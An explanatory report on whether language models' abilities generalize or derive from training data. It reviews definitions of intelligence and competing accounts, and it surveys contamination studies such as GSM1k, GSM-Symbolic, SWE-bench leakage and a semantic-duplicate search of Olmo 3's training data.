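# Testing whether a language model's general ability is its own or comes from its training data

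## The question, and what would count as an answer

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one piece at a time. The leading ones write software, translate between languages, pass professional exams and prove theorems. Companies train them on much of the text people have put online, which includes worked examples of nearly every task the models do well. So researchers disagree about what the performance shows. A model may be able to work out things that its training text did not contain, or it may be rewording answers and slightly adjusting methods that the text already held. This dispute is usually called "memorization versus generalization". It matters in practice because the two explanations lead to different forecasts for tasks that nobody has written about yet.

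Generality is the ability to do well on many kinds of task, including kinds nobody prepared the model for. Success on a task is data-derived competence if the training data contained the answer, or a method that fits the task with little change. It is de novo generalization if the data contained neither. A model can have plenty of both, and a single high score does not show how much of each it has.

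### How a model gets its abilities

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model receives some text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next a little more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can plausibly continue almost any kind of document. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller set of texts that the developers choose, such as questions with good answers.

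Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training, and it is used to make the "reasoning models" that companies have sold since 2024. The model writes several attempts at each question, a program checks the final answers, and the training procedure makes the attempts with correct answers more probable. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes this as fine-tuning a model on a filtered selection of its own output. If none of the model's attempts at a question is correct, the procedure has nothing to reward for that question.

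Researchers look at pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on 1% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If reinforcement learning then raises pass@1 to 60%, the model seems to have gained a new ability when judged by pass@1 alone, though it could already solve most of these problems within 100 attempts.

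*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studies a small model trained by reinforcement learning to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With examples in its prompt, the base model could already solve such problems in the same step-by-step format, and it seemed to check its answers using similar internal components. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can mislead. Where only a few answers are possible, a hundred guesses will include the right one by luck. A model that has learned the easier problems may also start to solve harder ones that it couldn't solve before, so pass@k before training is not a fixed limit on what training can add.

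A model can also learn a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, someone can invent a card game, type out the rules and ask the model for a move. The game won't be in the training data, but the data will include many other sets of rules along with examples of people applying them. It is unclear how far this ability extends. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a test in which models play a long strategic board game repeatedly. The models start out reasonably competent and have so far improved little, if at all, with practice.

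All of a trained model's abilities depend on its training data in some way, so the question of whether an ability is the model's own or comes from the data has no useful answer as it stands. It helps to ask what the data supplied. It may have supplied the answer, a method that the model then applied to a new case, or only a capacity to learn new methods, which the model used to find or pick up a method when given the task.

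A test score looks the same in all of these cases. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares the difficulty to a notorious interview question, why manhole covers are round. Answers from the first candidates to hear it may have revealed something about their analytical ability, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

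High scores on many tests don't settle the question either. Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, even in unrelated subjects. Epoch AI gives two possible reasons. Models may have an underlying general ability, something like IQ, or companies may buy training data for every subject before each release, which would raise all the scores together.

### Skill, and the price of skill

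François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines skill as performance at a given task, and intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. To judge a system's intelligence, we need to know not only its score but also its priors (what was built in before it learned anything), its experience (the relevant information it has received since), and the generalization difficulty (how far the test situations differ from those its experience covered).

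Chollet made these quantities precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A task has high generalization difficulty when the shortest program that does well on the practice cases gives little help in writing one that does well on the test cases. Without its weighting terms, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

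If two systems with no useful priors reach the same skill on the same task, the formula gives half the score to the one that needed twice as much relevant experience. Nobody can compute the formula for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. But it shows which quantities a fair comparison has to hold fixed.

The formula also shows how a model can score well without much general ability. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a puzzle contest based on Chollet's work, says that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill. For example, a company that wants a model to fill in tax forms could pay accountants to complete ten million of them, covering every combination of circumstances that comes up, and train the model on the result. The model would then do the job well and may be worth the money. But its success would be due to the accountants'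 work and the company's budget, and would give no reason to expect it to handle a different task, such as applying for planning permission.

Chollet wants the test task to be new to the developers as well as to the system. A programmer who foresees a task can write the solution into the software or put suitable examples into the training set. The system may then handle a situation it has never met only because its developer anticipated it. This condition is hard to meet with language models, because their developers read the same papers as everyone else and know which tests their customers will look at.

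One can accept Chollet's argument that skill can come from extensive training without accepting his definition of intelligence. A participant in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet's question is also about how efficiently a system learns, whereas this report asks whether a model's ability is its own or comes from its training data. A model that needed a thousand times more text than a person would score poorly on efficiency, but it might still solve problems for which its data held no method, so a poor score would not show that it was copying.

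### Three accounts of the same models

Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning, holds that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was put into it, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of many sources. This makes it inventive but unreliable, even at recall. On this account, nothing in training would give a model the systematic search that planning or proof requires. Kambhampati argues that fine-tuning on solved problems does not provide this search either, because it turns a reasoning task into one that the model can handle from memory.

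Reasoning models are harder for this account to explain, and Kambhampati and colleagues have extended it. They argue that reinforcement learning against a checking program amounts to "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval", meaning that the checker does the reasoning and training stores the results. They cite multiplication, where a model trained on numbers of one length soon loses its ability to guess well at longer ones and needs another round of training. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati says current models fall between pattern matching and reasoning, though nearer to pattern matching, and compares the text they write before answering to mumbling that jogs the memory.

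Some evidence supports the comparison. Gekhman and Herzig (2026) found in *Thinking to recall* that writing out reasoning helps models recall simple facts that need no steps, partly because related facts prime the right one. But they also found that models use the extra tokens for hidden computation, which is harder to explain if a model is purely a memory. A second weakness is that the account now allows for a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and for newer models to raise that limit. Unless someone specifies the limit in advance, the account can be made to fit almost any result.

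The psychologist Alison Gopnik and several co-authors approach the question from the social sciences. Gopnik (2023), in *Large Language Models as Cultural Technologies*, classed the models with writing, print and libraries, as ways for people to pass information to each other. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, added markets and bureaucracies to the comparison, since a price also condenses what thousands of people know into a form that others can use. In their example, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

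Models can still do more than repeat, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four co-authors, explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (CRS 2025). A model estimates what text tends to follow a given context, and it smooths those estimates by treating different-looking contexts as similar when they tend to have similar continuations. This lets it respond sensibly to a prompt that no one has ever typed. It has absorbed the formulas and conventions of many traditions and can apply them to new material. On this account, it lacks the ability to look at the world, form a new picture of it and revise that picture as evidence comes in.

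Other researchers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training procedure. When a model gives probability p to the token that came next, its penalty is −log2(p) bits. The sum of these penalties over a whole text is the size of the file that would store the text with the model as codebook, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. A table of sums for all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers takes up a lot of space, while the school method of adding columns and carrying takes a few lines. A model with limited space and enough text to predict should therefore do best by learning the method.

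Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized the argument in 2023 with the example of a detective novel. A model that has to predict the culprit's name on the last page does better if it has followed the clues. Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on compression. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would.

The compression argument shows that a general procedure would help a model predict text, but not that training finds one. A collection of rough shortcuts, each suited to a common kind of case, may predict ordinary text almost as well and be much easier to reach by small adjustments. Large models also have enough capacity to store many lookup tables alongside their procedures. Farrell and colleagues also start from compression, and borrow the description of models as "lossy JPEGs" of their training text, meaning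 copies that save space by dropping detail. Both sides agree that training discards most of the text, but they disagree about whether what remains is a blurred copy or a set of working rules. The answer could differ between subjects, such as arithmetic and tax law.

People also get most of their abilities from other people. Few people who can do long division would have invented it. Sahin describes the "ratchet effect" in human culture, by which each generation keeps what the last one knew and adds something to it. If using an inherited method ruled out reasoning, almost no engineer would count as reasoning. Farrell and colleagues accept the premise but reply that the effect depends on somebody, at some point, adding something new. That seems right, but it is a demanding standard that most people never meet in a working week. This is a reason to give people the same test as models wherever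 possible, and to be suspicious of any test that would classify an educated adult as merely retrieving what they had learned.

### How far a task lies from the data

The three accounts agree about familiar tasks, so the useful evidence comes from unfamiliar ones. The table orders tasks by distance from the training data, using an invented addition example in which the training set includes the line "27 + 65 = 92".

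| Distance | What the test asks | What the data supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 27 + 65 | The answer |
| Semantic duplicate | "Add sixty-five to twenty-seven" | The answer, in other words |
| Known method, new content | The sum of two twelve-digit numbers that appear together on no page | The method |
| New rules | 27 + 65 with every carry thrown away, which makes 82 | Part of the method, and practice in following instructions |
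| New domain | Combining unknown symbols by a rule the solver must infer from four examples | At most a capacity for finding rules |

Semantic duplicates deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they appear in real training data and a search for matching words misses them. The lower rows are harder to judge, because a domain that looks new may share its structure with an old one, and a published puzzle book may already contain arithmetic with dropped carries. Without access to the training data, a researcher can only estimate how much a task differs from it.

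If Kambhampati is right, models should start to make errors in the third row, once the numbers grow longer than those in the examples, and make many more in the fourth, where they may give the familiar answer, 92, instead of the correct one. Disguising a familiar problem should also lower accuracy, because it removes the cues that retrieval depends on, which is why his group renamed every object and action in its planning experiments. Farrell and colleagues expect accuracy to decline gradually, from highest in the situations most common in the training data to lowest in those that are rare or new. If training has produced general procedures, accuracy should hold steady in the third row whatever the digits, and drop only modestly in the fourth, provided the model has learned carrying as a step it can leave out. The compression argument gives no firm prediction for the last row, because a procedure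 for addition doesn't help with a problem that isn't addition. Success there depends on whether the model also learned from the text how to look for rules. ARC, the set of puzzles that Chollet published with the 2019 paper, is meant to test the kind of problem in that row.

### Subtracting one score from another

In the simplest experiment, a model is tested on two versions of a task, one that it may have seen and one that it cannot have seen. The gap is the score on the familiar version minus the score on the new one. Suppose a model scores 90 on a well-known test and 80 on a newly written one. The gap is 10 points, but contamination, the presence of the old questions in the training data, may not explain all of it.

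But the new test may just be harder. To find out, the researcher needs a control, here a group that has seen neither test. It could consist of people, or of models whose training ended before the old test came out. Say the control group scores 85 and 80. It lost 5 points with no prior exposure to lose, so the difference in difficulty explains 5 of the model's 10 points:

(90 − 80) − (85 − 80) = 5

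Exposure can therefore account for at most 5 points. The true figure could be lower because part of the gap may have other causes, such as a topic that the model happens to know well and that appears more often in the old test. This limit holds only if none of the control group has seen the old test. If some members had practised on it, the group's gap would be too large, and subtracting it would remove part of the effect of the model's own exposure. Even a gap of zero would show only that the model was not relying on remembered answers, because a model that had learned a standard method from its training data would do equally well on both tests.

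Subtracting the control group's gap from the model's can mislead when scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose a stronger model scores 99 on the old test and 95 on the new one. Its gap is 4 points and the control group's is 5, so the formula gives −1, as if exposure had done slight harm. But a difference in difficulty that changes the control group's score by 5 points would change a score of 95 by less, because so few questions remain to get wrong. Comparing odds is fairer. The control group's odds of a correct answer rise from 4 to 1 on the new test to about 5.7 to 1 on the old one, a factor of 1.42. The stronger model's odds on the new test are 19 to 1, and multiplying them by that factor gives an expected score of about 96.4 on the old test. The model scored 99, so about 2.6 points remain unexplained. The first example avoided this problem only because the model and the control group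 had the same score on the new test.

Unequal difficulty is a bigger problem when the new version is harder for everyone, but not by the same amount. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) encountered this problem in a carefully designed study, *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They gave models 500 positions that recur in master games, 500 that arose from random legal moves and appear in no master database, and 500 with pieces placed on random squares. They then used a strong chess program to measure how much each suggested move worsened the player's position. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 16 times as much per move in the positions with randomly placed pieces as in the positions from master games.

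That looks like a model relying on its training data, but scattered positions are evidently also harder to play well. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, also had average losses ranging from 3.9 hundredths of a pawn in its best category to 53.7 in its worst, a factor of almost 14. The engine is not a clean control, though, because its games against itself would seldom have produced such boards either. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the effects of novelty and difficulty on the quality of moves.

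They put more weight on illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. At its lowest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed illegal moves in 2.2% of the familiar positions and 72% of the scattered ones. For GPT-5, a moderate amount of reasoning cut the average loss in the scattered positions by 65%, with illegal moves counted as the largest possible loss. The count of illegal moves may still be flawed, because their rules for building scattered positions allow the player to move to be in check. A player in check has few legal moves, so a careless answer is more likely to be illegal. One next step they propose is to test rare but reachable positions matched for material and for the number of legal moves.

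## Writing a fresh copy of a known test

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can still measure its gap on a published test by writing new questions that match the old ones as closely as possible.

### A hand-written match for GSM8K

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. By 2024 the best models scored over 95%, and the problems and their solutions had been online for three years.

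The data company Scale AI then had people write 1,205 matching problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. To match the difficulty, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) estimated the number of steps in each GSM8K problem by counting the calculator marks in its solution (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). They then showed writers three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and asked for a new one of that length, keeping the mix of lengths the same as in GSM8K. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final review. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than the old ones, which could have made the problems harder for models, so the team dropped another 170 to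 make the answers in the two sets similar in size.

GSM1k seems to have matched GSM8K well. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. These fourteen are the kind of control group that the subtraction method needs, but the group was small and the exercise measured speed as much as accuracy. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets, but models that weak solve too few problems to reveal a modest difference in difficulty.

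The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size and version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

Even the models with large drops solved many problems they could not have seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of the new set right, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is over 25 times its size. Remembered questions can therefore explain only a small part of its score. GSM1k cannot show where the rest came from, because GSM8K also includes 7,473 training problems with worked solutions, and a model could have learned a suitable method from those.

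To see whether leaked questions caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues computed how probable each model's output would be to match the GSM8K test text. Models usually give higher probabilities to text from their training data. For a text of c characters, the measure is:

(1 ÷ c) × sum over tokens of log(probability of the token, given the text before it)

Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

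Some models were exceptions. Mixtral-8x22b gave the test text the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, gave the text a high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model that gave the text a low probability, had one of the largest drops. Its developers had trained it with feedback on each step of its solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback conveyed the right lines of reasoning even if the questions themselves never appeared. Developers may also collect practice problems that resemble a popular test, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it, and either of these could produce a drop even if no questions leaked.

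The strongest models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered test questions out of the training data more carefully, or because the models were so good at new problems that having seen the old ones added little. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. High scores also leave little room for a drop. A model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided gains at most 5 percentage points from memorizing every answer, so the absence of a drop is no evidence that its data was clean.

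GSM1k covers models from 2024 and earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 recent models newly written questions that most people find easy, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly. On elementary questions, the leading models now lose very little accuracy just because the questions are new.

### New numbers in old questions

Hiring people to write a thousand problems is slow. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, marking the names and numbers that could change and the conditions that keep the answer sensible. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions that needed the same steps as the originals.

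Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Scores also varied between sets of new versions, by about 15 points for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. This could be because the models had memorized the original answers, which stay correct when only the names change, or because the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

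Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that a score on 100 questions is a noisy measurement. If a model gets each question right with probability p, its score out of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)). Llama3-8B scored 74 on the original questions, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.4 and a plausible range of roughly 65 to 82. Its scores on the 50 new sets ran from about 69 to 81, so chance alone could explain their spread.

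Noise is a less obvious explanation for why 21 of 25 models scored lower, because chance would almost never produce so lopsided a result if the models were independent. But they all answered the same 100 original questions, and if those happened to have easier numbers than the new versions, every model's score would tend to drop.

The numbers in the originals were easier. In the example template in *GSM-Symbolic*, the total is 62 toys in the original question but between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. They estimated that the larger numbers would cut Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting every sum in that question right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point drop is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points across all the templates. But the estimated effect for Llama3-8B was only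 0.8 points, and a single template is weak evidence about all 100.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that its numbers are systematically larger than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. They also reran 20 of the models, using an analysis that gives each template its own level of difficulty so that 50 versions of one question do not count as 50 independent results. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. Phi-2's drop was also no longer significant when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the changes in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B except patterns learned in training.

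The scores of the other 12 models may also have dropped without the reanalysis detecting it, because a comparison based on 100 original questions will often miss a real change of a few points. The reanalysis also covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, the new numbers give only weak evidence of memorization for most of the models, and no evidence against the possibility that all of them learned their methods from similar problems.

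Rewording questions has given no clearer answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Two of the six models tested scored almost 14 points lower on the paraphrased questions, while GPT-4o scored 9 points higher. The sample is small, and GPT-4o may do better on its own wording. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

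### Facts that do not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that don't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered scores by as much as 65 points, and putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt barely helped some models.

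The drop is too large to be noise or the effect of slightly larger numbers. But it is poor evidence that the models remembered answers, because they went wrong by doing an extra calculation, which is better described as distraction. School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number it finds. That habit would come from the data, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest, but people who have sat many school tests may have it too, and the experiment had no human control group.

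Some of the clauses may also have been ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with added clauses, so the rerun used 945 new ones with clauses written by Opus. Scores fell about as far as they had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classed the clauses as truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, accuracy was at most 2 points below normal, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

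This result weakens the claim that current models cannot ignore irrelevant facts, but the filter was strict. It removed a remark that some goods had been on sale for €12 last month, which most people would ignore if the question gave today's price. A language model used to pick out clearly irrelevant clauses may well pick the ones that other language models can handle. A second model, used as a check, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. It would be better to ask people which clauses they would ignore.

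### Leaked repairs and broken tests

Leakage is easier to demonstrate when the answer is long and distinctive. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. Developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores with many of their releases. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped doing so. It cited two problems, one that makes scores too low and one that makes them too high.

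Scores are too low because some of the hidden tests reject correct repairs. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole set. Some tests require a detail missing from the bug report, such as a new function's name. Others check for repairs to bugs that the report does not describe. If none of the faulty tasks could be solved from the report alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

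Leaked solutions raise scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the human-written fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks. For one task, Gemini output parts of the description and the fix when given only the task's identification number, which it could hardly have done without having been trained on the material. OpenAI published examples but did not publish how many tasks had leaked or estimate how many points they added.

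The two faults also interact. A test that requires an unmentioned detail is nearly impossible for someone working from the report, but easy for a model that has seen the repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", and the model mentioned in its written reasoning that the Django project had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. This does not prove that the task had leaked, because the parameter is in Django's public release notes, which an experienced human programmer might also know.

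OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which the same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks are also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include some passes on broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

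### Secret questions and familiar formats

An obvious remedy for leakage is to keep the questions secret. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined how well this works, as part of a study of 60 tests. They call a test saturated when the scores of the leading models are too close to tell apart. Their index compares the difference between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error, the amount by which such a difference typically varies by chance:

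saturation = exp(−(difference ÷ standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 tests. Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not keep a test useful.

However, only 4 of the 60 tests were private. If half of all public tests saturate and secrecy lowers the rate to 25%, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two of the four private tests would saturate. In that case, the sample would show no benefit from secrecy.

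If the finding holds up, it suggests that leaked questions are not the main reason tests stop distinguishing the leading models. Models may have improved at the tasks, or developers may have trained them on similar ones, and either would raise scores on secret questions too. Public tests may still be contaminated, because five models that had all seen the answers would get similar scores, just as five capable ones would. The index can also be high when all the leading models do badly. Even secret questions are not fully secret, since testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it. The GSM1k team did this and had to assume that the companies would not train on the questions.

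Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied what happens when developers prepare a model for a kind of test without using its questions, which they call "training on the test task". For example, a developer who knows that customers will look at MMLU might add many other multiple-choice questions to the training data. This distorts comparisons between models, though the researchers do not regard it as cheating. Two models might know the same amount of law, but one that has practised choosing a letter from A to D could score 70 while the other, unused to the format, scores 55.

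On MMLU, newer models did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. After that, newer and older models trained with the same amount of computation scored about the same, so the newer models' apparent advantage had come from better preparation for the test. The sudden jumps that larger models had seemed to show in several abilities also largely disappeared.

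A fresh copy of the test cannot detect this kind of preparation, because practice with a format helps as much on new questions as on old ones. The adjustment does detect it, but cannot show exactly what the model learned from the practice. Fine-tuning may help a model use knowledge it already had, and may also teach it some of the methods the test requires.

### Slips that look like memory

A model may also answer one version of a question correctly and fail on another even when neither version has leaked. *Humanity's First Exam*, from Google DeepMind, contains 544 new prompts arranged in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a family.

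Occasional errors are enough to produce a drop of about this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right about 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The prompts were new, so a model that got one variant right and missed the next probably wasn't relying on a remembered answer to the first.

Not all of the errors are random. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Kelly and colleagues also built the families only from prompts that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the exam over-represents questions that are difficult for models. Neither the visual errors nor this selection suggests memorization.

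Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that changing only the names in a question changed models' scores, and wrote that they would not expect this from a pupil who understood the mathematics. But an unreliable model's scores would also vary, whether or not its methods came from its training data. Researchers can better distinguish memorization from unreliability by giving a model the original and the changed question many times, with some randomness in its output. A model that has memorized the original should get it right almost every time and repeatedly fail on the new version, while a model that is merely unreliable should occasionally fail on each.

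## Searching the training data for the test questions

A new version of a test can show how much a model relied on the old questions, but not what its training data contained. Companies keep the training data for most leading models secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published the text from every stage of Olmo 3's training, and anyone can search it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data for questions from four tests. MBPP consists of short Python programming tasks that a beginner could solve, and CodeForces consists of competition programming problems. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. They also used the murder mysteries from MuSR, which are long stories with two suspects. They mainly looked for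 semantic duplicates, which are training items worded differently from a test question but so close to it that learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question.

### A search by meaning

The search covered about 260 GB of text, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from the later stages of training. An embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers, processed every passage and every test question. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists a and b are is their cosine similarity:

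cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A search that compares embeddings can match an English question with a solution in Java or one with Chinese comments.

Two passages can be close without posing the same problem, so Spiesberger and colleagues also used language models to check for duplicates. For each MBPP and CodeForces question, they took the closest 0.1% of passages in each of five training datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash classify 100 of them as duplicates or not. They then used the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs that Flash had marked as duplicates.

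They also labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. It flagged at least 96% of the pairs that had the same task, but when the training item's task was more general than the test question's, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces questions. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge misses more duplicates than it falsely reports and they searched only a sample of the pretraining data. But a question counts as duplicated if just one of 100 passages matches, so even rare false matches could inflate the figures. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated passages, and its errors were independent, it would find a "duplicate" for 99.4% of questions that had none (1 − 0.95^100).

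The MBPP result holds despite this objection, because about 40% of the passages sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates, far more than errors of that size could produce. The CodeForces result is less certain. The judge made few false matches on the CodeForces pairs checked by hand, and the second model should have removed some of those, but a remaining error rate of only 0.5% would still produce a false match for 39% of questions. Counting only the closest passage to each question gives a more cautious figure of 28.4% of CodeForces questions with a duplicate.

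The search found nothing similar to the MuSR questions, but at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles appeared word for word in the data for reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error. Olmo's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the leaked puzzles. The score had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, during the previous stage, whose data contained no copies of the puzzles.

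Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, typically with filters that delete any text sharing a long run of words or characters with a question. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and applied them to the semantic duplicates they had found. The most effective filter, which OpenAI described for GPT-4, looks for shared strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. They would probably catch more in raw data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered theirs and may have removed the easiest duplicates to catch. But the model was trained on the filtered data, where these filters catch very few of the semantic duplicates.

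### What a duplicate supplies

One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Olmo's fine-tuning data contains the same problem in different words, along with a solution that goes through the list and calls itself whenever it reaches an inner list. A model that has learned this solution can solve the MBPP problem almost entirely from memory.

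Other pairs are less alike. In another MBPP question, the solver is given a string of 0s and 1s and must find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any unbroken stretch. In the matching training item, the solver must find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch in a list of whole numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems have the same solution. The training item supplies the method for finding the largest sum, but the solver still has to think of recoding the 0s and 1s this way.

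Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort the confirmed pairs by type. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems shared an algorithm but had different statements. Near-verbatim copies, which are what people usually mean by leaked questions, made up only 15% and 2% respectively.

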